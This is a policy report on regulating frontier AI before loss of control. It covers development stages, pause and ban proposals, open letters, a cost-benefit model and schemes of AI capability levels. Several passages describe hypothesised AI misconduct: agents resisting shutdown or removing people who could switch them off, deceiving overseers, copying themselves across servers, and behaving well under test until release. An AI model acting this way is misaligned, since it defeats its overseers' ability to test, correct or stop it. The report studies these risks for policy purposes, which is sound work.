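# Should advanced AI be regulated before it becomes uncontrollable?

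## What is being proposed, and what "uncontrollable" means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Some researchers, lawmakers and heads of AI companies want pre-emptive regulation, meaning laws that bind the developers of frontier AI before it can escape human control. They argue that no law could help afterwards. Critics answer that legislators cannot write sound rules for a danger that nobody yet understands well, or that rival states would ignore such rules.

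The two sides often mean different things by the same terms. "Regulation" can mean anything from a duty to report accidents to a worldwide ban, and people use "loss of control" both for a chatbot that gets past a filter and for human extinction.

### How developers build a frontier model, and where a rule could apply

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the data through a neural network, a large web of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units whenever the network makes a mistake. Those strengths are the model's "weights". Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised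 chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for example by rewarding outputs they want and penalising others. They then combine it with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful requests, and deploy the system. After that, they monitor and update it.

No one at any stage writes out what the model will do. Developers find out by testing it, but test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use.

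The same model can answer questions in a chat window or work as an agent. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, defines an agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools at its disposal. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding code that gives it a memory, a browser and the use of a computer, and letting it work through a task step by step. An agent can itself send the wrong message or delete the wrong files, whereas a chatbot's bad advice takes effect only if a person acts on it.

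A rule could apply at several points in this sequence. Pre-training is the easiest to observe from outside because it needs so many chips. Legislators can set a threshold in compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a model, counted in floating-point operations) and attach duties to every model above it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during use, so a threshold on pre-training alone covers less than it once did.

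The next opportunity comes when training ends. Companies use new models internally, where outsiders know little about them, and a rule that applies only on public release does not cover this use. That could matter a great deal if a company is using the new model to build the next one. Some proposals therefore include a fixed waiting period after training, during which the developer may not use a new model to build more capable ones.

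Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and nobody can recall them, so any preventive rule has to apply before release. A company that keeps the weights and sells access can still withdraw the model later, and a regulator can order it to do so.

### Two ways of losing control

In this report, "loss of control" means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people can no longer correct or stop them. Both conditions are necessary. A system that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off has only malfunctioned, as most software eventually does.

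Published definitions of loss of control differ on how permanent the loss must be. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared them and found no consensus. In the *International AI Safety Report*, control is lost only when there is no clear path to regaining it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the loss may be reversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader, covering a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: "deviation" for events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control for permanent catastrophes such as human extinction.

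If the law counts every deviation as a loss of control, regulators will receive a stream of alarms and may stop paying attention. A duty that begins only at strict loss of control would come too late for anyone to enforce. The argument for early rules concerns the two more serious degrees, although the incidents that could warn of them will usually look like deviations.

Control is also distinct from alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that alignment with the developer's aims is sufficient for control but not necessary. Safety measures such as monitoring and restricted access might keep a misaligned system under control. Regulators therefore need not wait for alignment to be solved before setting useful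 requirements.

Most people imagine losing control of AI suddenly, because the systems themselves resist correction. Researchers call this active loss of control. It does not require malice or consciousness. The usual explanation, which Uuk and colleagues summarise, is that having resources, staying switched on and avoiding interference help an agent achieve almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable agent will tend to seek all three. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, three conditions would have to hold together: the system has the abilities needed to undermine control (such as deceiving its overseers or copying itself to other machines), it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Rules can target any of these conditions. For example, a limit on training targets the abilities, and restrictions on what an agent may access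 target the opportunity.

People could also lose control gradually, without any machine resisting them. Suppose a bank lets an AI system approve its loans and does well, so its competitors do the same. The loan officers leave and nobody trains new ones, while the system's decisions become too complex for the remaining staff to check. The bank can still switch the system off, but then it would have to stop lending. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this passive loss of control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the idea to a whole society, in which human influence over the economy, the state and culture gradually declines even though no single advance in AI is decisive and no system is hostile. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence.

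The two pairs of terms do not match perfectly. An AI system might resist oversight in small steps over many months, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers gradual emergence more likely for loss of control in general. Still, the difference between sudden and gradual loss matters for anyone who wants rules "before" control is lost. To prevent a sudden loss, a rule has to be in force before anyone trains or deploys the particular system that would cause it. A gradual loss has no such deadline, and a cap on training would do little to prevent it, because the trouble lies in how banks, ministries and armies use systems that may each follow instructions. Most of the proposals below are designed with sudden loss in mind.

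### Four proposals that are easy to confuse

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties | Test models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, while development continues | It would not; the duties are permanent |
| Pacing | Slow the growth of capabilities without stopping it | When safety work has caught up |
| Pause | Halt training or research that would make frontier AI more capable | On a set date, or once a condition holds |
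| Ban on superintelligence | Refrain from building AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks | Never, or once specified conditions hold |

Only safety duties have so far made much progress in legislation. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires developers to identify and report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control. Laws of this type do not limit how fast companies develop AI. The lawmakers behind three such state laws evidently saw this gap. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted in September, they asked the companies to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing development, and said this was probably the only kind of mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe.

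In practice the categories can overlap. If a law forbids a developer to continue until its model passes a safety test, the duty becomes a pause for that company if the model fails. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, favours this approach, although he had long thought a general slowdown premature. Supporters of a ban sometimes describe it as a safety duty. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The distinction is logically fair, but the demand would have the same effect as a ban for a developer that cannot prove its system is safe.

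### Who has asked for what

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good among the founders of computing who worried about losing control of AI. Good, a British mathematician, wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes the passage, in which he called the first such machine the last invention humanity need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he was not asking for restraint.

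Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told US state governors in July 2017 that AI should be regulated before it causes harm. Normally, he said, bad things happen, the public protests, and years later a government sets up a regulatory agency. He thought this tolerable for ordinary dangers but not for a threat to civilisation. "By the time we are reactive in AI regulation, it's too late", he said, in remarks from the Guardian reproduced in Joe.My.God.'s *Elon Musk Warns*. In the quoted remarks, he called for regulation in general and proposed no particular rule.

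The first widely known request for a specific measure came in March 2023, when signatories of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed, and the institute's *Make AI Safe* puts the total at 33,707 signatures. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, together with hundreds of experts, but it did not commit them to any measure.

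On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support. Signatories included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the retired US admiral Mike Mullen, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number of signatories at more than 50,000. No head of a leading AI company appears among the names in the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The announcement defines superintelligence more loosely than usual, as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. Read literally, this definition would bring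 the prohibition into force sooner than many readers might expect from the word "superintelligence".

On 28 July 2026, staff at the AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that automated AI research might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing that research. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatories at launch, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter. An early tally reproduced by thezvi put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's and DeepMind's combined,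 so the letter had far stronger backing at the top of these companies than across their staff.

By signing, people asked only for the means to bring about a slowdown later, not for a slowdown now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the wording was too soft and that the "security measures" the signatories wanted time for would be futile against machines that improve themselves. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI helped shape the text, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. The signatories cited competitive pressure on both companies and countries as their reason for not simply slowing down themselves.

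### The argument, premise by premise

Put together from these sources, the case for acting early runs as follows.

1. Later stages of AI may be uncontrollable.
2. They may arrive faster than law can respond.
3. The harm may be irreversible.
4. Early rules would make that harm less likely.
5. Enough states would keep to the rules for them to work.

Governments should therefore adopt binding rules now, before anyone knows whether control will in fact be lost.

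The warnings about control, speed and irreversibility all contain the word "may", so pointing out that catastrophe is unproven does not refute them. Experts disagree widely about how likely it is, and the UN panel says only that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. How likely catastrophe must be to justify regulation depends on the drawbacks of the rules. But a person can accept all these warnings and still reject early regulation, because they doubt that a law written today would cover the right things or because they expect the United States or China to cheat.

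The proposals also depend on the premises to different degrees. A reporting duty in California does some good even if no other government copies it, so the case for it depends little on the fifth premise. A ban on superintelligence depends on that premise almost entirely, because one capable state that ignored the ban could defeat its purpose. The second premise matters less for gradual loss of control, where the danger is that each step looks harmless and people cannot retrace the steps later, however slowly they took them. The staff who signed in July 2026 drew a weaker conclusion than the one above, that governments should build the brakes now and decide later whether to use them.

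## Why supporters say the rules must come first

### Early control and late knowledge

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem governments face with new technologies. Early on, they can easily change a technology's course, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are clear, companies have invested in the technology and people have arranged their lives around it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by this point "control has become costly and slow". For example, scientists traced the smog over Los Angeles to car exhaust in the 1950s, when millions of Americans already depended on driving.

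Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the same difficulty with AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 his company expected AI to become capable of producing biological weapons or behaving dangerously on its own, but could not tell what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He feared that a law written then would miss the main dangers, so Anthropic supported only disclosure rules. By 2026 he considered the risks clear and wanted binding tests. He now worries that Congress can take several years to act.

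Collingridge's dilemma describes a way of failing early as well as a way of failing late, so it does not by itself favour early rules. Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling think many who cite him neglect this advice, which is a reason to avoid both building a machine that nobody can switch off and passing a law that nobody can repeal.

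Some campaigners believe there is a period in which governments both know enough about AI and have enough control over it to regulate it well. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, describes a "fleeting window" in which AI is powerful enough to alarm politicians but not yet to threaten extinction, and only a few companies can build it. Amodei also wrote of a window of opportunity in 2026, so it has lasted longer than "fleeting" suggests. But nobody can know in advance when it will end, and supporters of early rules think the consequences of missing it would be unlike those of regulating cars too late.

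### Why learning from accidents might fail

Most safety laws have come after harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article covering several decades of cases, describes the usual course of American environmental regulation, in which people put millions of dirty cars on the road and only then start cleaning them up. Regulation does catch up, and the article counts many such cases as successes, provided the environment doesn't collapse in the meantime.

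Learning from an accident also requires people who are still able to act on the lesson. The Chernobyl reactor fire of 1986 killed about 35 people shortly afterwards, and one projection puts later deaths from cancer at about 4,000. Engineers could still study what had gone wrong, and governments could order changes at other reactors. A serious loss of control over AI might leave nobody able to do either.

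*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, describes how people could lose control of AI. The paper, released in 2023 and published in final form by *Science* in May 2024, says an autonomous system pursuing the wrong goal might copy itself across servers around the world, acquire money, win people's trust and exploit security flaws in the computers that run banks or armies. If it did so skilfully enough, people would struggle to intervene. The paper notes that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and warns that for AI "decades could be too long".

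In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity gets only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence. Engineers can practise on weaker systems, but they cannot learn from those whether a method would restrain a system strong enough to overpower humanity. In their view, the first real test comes when such a system exists, and if the method fails, nobody survives to improve it. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach for repairs after launch. Many probes have failed, although their designers understood them far better than anyone understands a neural network.

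*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes a more technical version of this argument about "long-term planning agents", algorithms that make plans and prefer those they expect to better serve a given goal over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the system to maximize a numerical reward. Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy that the surest way for a very advanced agent of this kind to keep receiving its reward would be to remove anything that might interrupt it, including people who could switch it off, so it would probably take control if it could.

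Cohen thinks regulators have no valid way to test a sufficiently capable agent for this tendency. If testers give it a real opportunity to escape, it may succeed. If the opportunity is fake, the agent may recognise this and behave well until its release. He said such tricks could work on weaker agents for years, and be reported in hundreds of papers, but then fail with the first agent that recognised them.

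The weakest point in both versions is the assumption that no serious but survivable accident will come first, because governments could learn from one as they learned from smog. Amodei reports a warning of roughly this kind. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned out to be so good at hacking that policymakers became noticeably more willing to act, even though no catastrophe had occurred. But that discovery concerned what a model can do when people direct it, which testers can often find out. Cohen's problem is what an agent would do once it could get away with misbehaving, and a clean record provides little evidence about that.

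Governments and scientists have occasionally acted before any harm occurred. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts how biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, in the 1970s while experts assessed whether a modified organism might spread catastrophically. The work then resumed under stricter laboratory rules and no disaster followed, though the article notes that the biologists may have been lucky. Supporters of a pause can fairly cite this as proof that restraint is possible, but the conditions were unusually good. Public agencies paid for much of the research, and the scientists were a small community who knew one another. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they are competing companies. The article places AI among the hardest technologies to regulate, because the name covers so many different activities that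 a rule can easily restrict the wrong ones.

### How long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act shows how long regulation can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, four years and three months after the proposal, and legislators scheduled the Commission's power to fine those developers to begin a year later.

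When the Commission made its proposal, OpenAI's leading model was GPT-3, from 2020. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. The numbered generations were about two and a half years apart, with many smaller improvements released in between. The proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, after ChatGPT had made such models famous. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, describes the Act as an attempt at "future-proof" regulation, flexible enough to update as the technology changes.

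A single state can pass a law faster than a group of 27 countries. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced in January 2025, although the governor had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024. But Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that a government also needs years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design suitable legal powers. They expect a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable to be too late for a proportionate response.

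Supporters of early rules worry less about the number of model generations than about the chance that one of them brings a sudden jump. Davidson (2023), in *The Danger of Runaway AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, warned that the danger could emerge very suddenly if AI had sped up AI research, and that rules written in response might come too late. In 2026 he told Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that he saw perhaps a 50% chance of such runaway progress within five years. If he is right, a law that took as long as the AI Act would have only slightly better than even odds of arriving first. This is one researcher's rough estimate, and runaway progress would not necessarily mean losing control of AI.

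To get around the delay, Bengio and colleagues propose that legislators pass the law now but write its strict requirements to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, and to relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how soon the danger will come could then support the same law. This works only if someone can tell when a model has reached a milestone. Bengio and colleagues concede that current tests can demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so they want large safety margins. As a result, the strict requirements would sometimes apply to harmless models.

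### When an early rule is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps to separate the disagreements. Suppose an early rule costs *C*, including any benefits of AI that it delays. Let *p* be the chance that the danger arrives before a later rule could apply, *D* the loss if it does, and *e* the fraction of this risk that the early rule removes. If the danger never arrives, or arrives late enough for a later rule to deal with it equally well, the early rule achieves nothing extra. So acting early pays when

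*e* × *p* × *D* > *C*.

The table uses invented figures of $100 billion for *C* and $10 trillion for *D*. It shows the expected loss that the rule prevents, in billions of dollars, so the rule is worth its cost wherever the number exceeds 100.

| | Rule removes 1% of the risk | Rule removes 20% | Rule removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1% chance that danger comes first** | 1 | 20 | 50 |
| **10% chance** | 10 | 200 | 500 |
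| **50% chance** | 50 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

On this calculation, someone who puts the danger at 50% should still reject a rule that removes only 1% of it, and someone who puts the danger at 1% should reject even a well-designed rule. Most arguments about timing concern *p*, the probability of the danger. Whether legislators can write a competent rule affects *e*, the share of the danger the rule would remove, which matters just as much.

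Amodei's doubts in 2023 and 2024 were of this second kind. He says Anthropic has repeatedly found with its own voluntary safety policy that a company following a rigid list of requirements for future models is likely to spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that hardly matter, while the list omits some of the largest risks. A statute is much harder to change than a company's policy. Winter and Bullock give an older example, the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping. The personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once.

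Supporters of early rules would object that $10 trillion is far too little for a catastrophe. Ten years of the world's economic output is more than $1,000 trillion, and with a loss of that size, even the least favourable case in the table roughly breaks even. If *D* is the loss from human extinction, one can argue for almost any value, and the cost of the rule seems to stop mattering.

Winter and Bullock object to this step for two reasons. First, advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, so delaying it could also do enormous harm. Second, if democracies restrict research while authoritarian states continue, the total danger might not fall. In the formula, *e* would then be zero, or negative if less careful developers took the lead. A negative *e* would be disastrous if *D* is very large, so a large *D* can justify a rule only if there is good reason to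 think the rule helps.

Bengio and colleagues give no figures but write that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". This is easy to accept for preparation in the narrow sense, such as hiring inspectors or requiring companies to report incidents, where *C* is small, but it is less obvious for a ban.

The calculation so far leaves out what lawmakers would learn by waiting. Let *L* be the value of writing the rule later with better knowledge, and *s* the share of that value which an early rule destroys because it is hard to change. Lawmakers can collect *L* only if the danger has not arrived in the meantime, which has a chance of 1 − *p*. Acting early now pays when

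*e* × *p* × *D* > *C* + *s* × (1 − *p*) × *L*.

This example uses the middle of the table, where the rule prevents an expected loss of $200 billion, and sets *L* at $300 billion. If nobody can change the early rule (*s* = 1), the right-hand side is $370 billion and it is better to wait. If lawmakers can amend it easily and lose only a tenth of what they would have learned (*s* = 0.1), the right-hand side falls to $127 billion and they should act. The danger and the rule's effectiveness are the same in both cases. The example applies Collingridge's advice about correctable decisions to the law itself.

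Winter and Bullock believe that regulation is usually harder to undo than people expect, so they would assign a high *s* to most restrictions. They prefer to build expertise and legal powers now and restrict later if necessary. This has few drawbacks and also lowers *p*, because a prepared government can bring a rule into force faster. Cohen and colleagues have reason to put *L* lower. If tests cannot reveal how a sufficiently capable agent would behave, years of watching weaker ones will teach regulators little about it. Better theory could help, and researchers can work on it during a ban.

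### What the rules should apply to

Supporters who agree on timing must still decide what the law should restrain. In his essay, Davidson proposed requiring frontier developers to hold a government licence, with safety standards and an authority to enforce them. Because the danger does not depend on any particular use of AI, he wanted to regulate how companies develop these systems as well as the products they sell. Only a few companies would need a licence. In 2026 he told Gultasli that it was probably too early to pause development, but that governments should have an international agreement ready for when a pause became necessary.

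Bengio and colleagues would make the rules depend on what a system can do. Developers of frontier models would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay within acceptable limits, as aircraft makers already do. They want governments to be ready to license or halt the development of systems that could escape human control, and to be able to restrict how much autonomy AI has in key roles in society. Restricting autonomy would address the gradual loss of control, which limits on training mostly do not address.

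Cohen and colleagues would base the rules on how a system works. They would ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate humans, however capable, because he expects them to act much as humans would. In 2024 he described chatbots as a hybrid whose strength came mainly from imitating text and only weakly from reinforcement learning. Companies have since relied more on reinforcement learning in post-training, so the exemption would probably cover fewer frontier systems today. He accepts that a ban would also catch some harmless systems, but argues that waiting for a more exact boundary would be too dangerous.

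The ban and the broader plan are compatible. Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell co-wrote both papers, which *Science* published within seven weeks of each other. Yudkowsky and Soares would allow much less. They want an international ban that nobody can avoid by choosing another design, and suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also outlaw publishing research into more efficient AI methods, since these would let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

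Supporters also disagree about whether a rule can wait until a company wants to release its model. Amodei proposes that outside examiners test frontier models and that the government have the power to block or reverse a release, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, considers this too late. Its *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that thieves could steal a dangerous model before its release, or staff could let it out by accident. Meta's LLaMA model got out without the company intending it. If Cohen is right that an AI could recognise a test and behave differently during it, testing would also be less reliable for AI than for aircraft.

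## Accounts that divide AI progress into stages

Supporters of early rules want them in force before AI reaches a dangerous stage, so they need an account of what the stages are and how to recognise the next one. Researchers and companies have proposed several such accounts. Each measures something different, so a system can be far along one scale and near the start of another.

### Narrow, general and superintelligent AI

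The simplest account has three stages. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, can do most of the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of that work.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom placed the danger at the step from AGI to superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that this step might take decades or only days, and that if it took days, people would have no time to work out how to control the result. He concluded that researchers must solve the problem of control before anyone builds a superintelligence. Bostrom was writing mainly about research, but his argument also applies to law, because a government that starts work on regulation only when AGI arrives may be too late.

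It might not even know that AGI had arrived, because people define the term so differently. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can do almost any work that needs human intelligence. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which sets puzzle tests for AI, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. OpenAI defines it as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

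These differences became important in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model as AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) disagreed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He argued that good scores on a puzzle test do not prove general intelligence, and he expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of economically valuable work, so nobody outside the company could say whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of AGI. If a law took effect "at AGI", people would first dispute whether it already applied.

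### Grading performance and generality separately

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single line between narrow AI and AGI with a grid called "Levels of AGI". Its axes are performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well). *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares the grid to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds for general systems from "Competent" upwards.

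| Level | Performance required across most tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

Morris and colleagues rated narrow systems separately from general ones. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", whereas the chatbots of 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI". They also linked the levels to risks, and expected most concerns about human extinction to arise at the two highest. They graded autonomy separately from capability, which suits a discussion of control because people can give a mediocre system much more freedom to act than a highly capable one.

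The systems of late 2026 are hard to place on this grid. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model can install and test software, analyse scientific data and fill in tax forms, and that it has helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics. "Competent" seems a fair grade for such office work, and in mathematics the best models now do things that no human had managed. Any higher overall grade depends on which tasks the examiner chooses. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of the scheme. The link between percentiles and levels is not fully specified, there is no fixed procedure for revising either, and the choice of tests remains tied to Google DeepMind, which develops frontier models itself.

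According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the generality axis used by Morris and colleagues has only two values, narrow and general, and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are.

Google DeepMind has since moved away from a single grade. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris, divide intelligence into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would test an AI system on each faculty and compare it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The result is a profile with no overall level. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the median person on even one faculty to struggle with some real tasks. They acknowledge that several faculties, including learning and attention, still lack good tests.

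### OpenAI's levels and the milestones of *AI 2027*

In July 2024, OpenAI showed its staff its own five-level scale of AI progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as people, agents that take actions, "innovators" that aid invention, and AI that can do the work of an organisation. Quartz reported that a reasoner should match someone with a doctorate but no tools, and that an agent should be able to act for its user for several days. OpenAI's executives thought the company was then at level one and close to level two.

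Two years later the company's models worked as agents, and by July 2026 one of them had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. That puts OpenAI on level four, at least in mathematics, and the only level left is AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. But the reported definitions don't mention dangers at any level, and they include no tests. Fortune (2024) said the five levels might make OpenAI's progress look systematic and "metrics-based".

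The most influential milestones in the debate about timing come from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how AI might develop if companies automated their own research. In the story, AI becomes a superhuman coder, then a superhuman AI researcher, and finally a superintelligence, all during 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, although their median estimates were somewhat later. They presented the story as a prediction, not a recommendation.

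Several of them work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has since defined its milestones by choices a company would make:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
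- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

The group sees the main danger at the Superhuman AI Researcher stage, because such a system could take over the work of building its successors. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that companies "are not on track to align" one and call for a pause, or at least substantial pacing, before it exists. This stage is much earlier than Bostrom's superintelligence or the top levels of Morris's grid, and it would not require AI to be good at everything.

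The definitions are clear and avoid the question of what counts as intelligence, but they are less useful to an inspector. No company will dismiss its entire research staff to find out whether it has crossed the threshold, so outsiders would have to trust the company's guess about what would happen without them.

### Company safety levels

In 2023, Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The levels classify models by how much harm they could do, and each higher level requires stronger protection against misuse and theft. A model that is poor at most human tasks may still need strict safeguards because it is good at one dangerous thing.

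Anthropic first applied level 3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help someone with basic technical training build a chemical or biological weapon, though it had not established this. This uncertainty was enough to trigger the safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues recommend for the law. The approach implies that developers should have the safeguards for a level ready before a model reaches it. However, Anthropic both writes the levels and decides which one applies.

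| Scheme | What it measures | Where it places the danger | Where the systems of late 2026 stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, general, superintelligent | Range of abilities, then superiority over humans | The step from AGI to superintelligence | No longer narrow; people dispute whether they are AGI |
| Levels of AGI | Performance against skilled adults, and range of tasks | Mostly at Virtuoso and Superhuman | Plausibly Competent, and far higher in mathematics |
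| OpenAI's five levels | The kind of work AI can do | Not stated | Level four in mathematics |
| AI Futures Project | Whether AI could replace coders, researchers and other experts | At the Superhuman AI Researcher | Short of that milestone |
| Anthropic's safety levels | Capacity for serious harm | At every level that demands new safeguards | Level 3 reached in 2025 |

A legislator using OpenAI's scale would conclude that AI has nearly reached the end of it, while one using the Levels of AGI might conclude that three levels remain. The schemes also differ on the order of events. Bostrom puts general ability before the most dangerous stage. The AI Futures Project allows that a system could be an outstanding AI researcher but lack some of the abilities that other definitions of AGI require.

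### Uneven abilities and the example of ARC-AGI-3

A single sequence of stages does not describe AI progress well, because AI's abilities do not improve at roughly the same pace. Researchers often call these abilities "jagged", because a model can excel at one task and fail at another that most people find easier. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores systems from 0% to 100% on the abilities of a well-educated adult, found that models at the time performed impressively on complex tests but lacked many core abilities.

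The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026. The player gets a grid of coloured cells and a few controls, but no instructions or stated goal. It has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan its moves. The games use no language and require no specialised knowledge. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything at random does not help. In the ARC Prize Foundation's tests, humans could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored below 1%.

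By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open mathematical problems and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed, yet it still did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI writes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this puzzled its staff. They found that the official test setup was discarding the model's reasoning between moves. When they let the model keep that reasoning and condense its long history, its score tripled.

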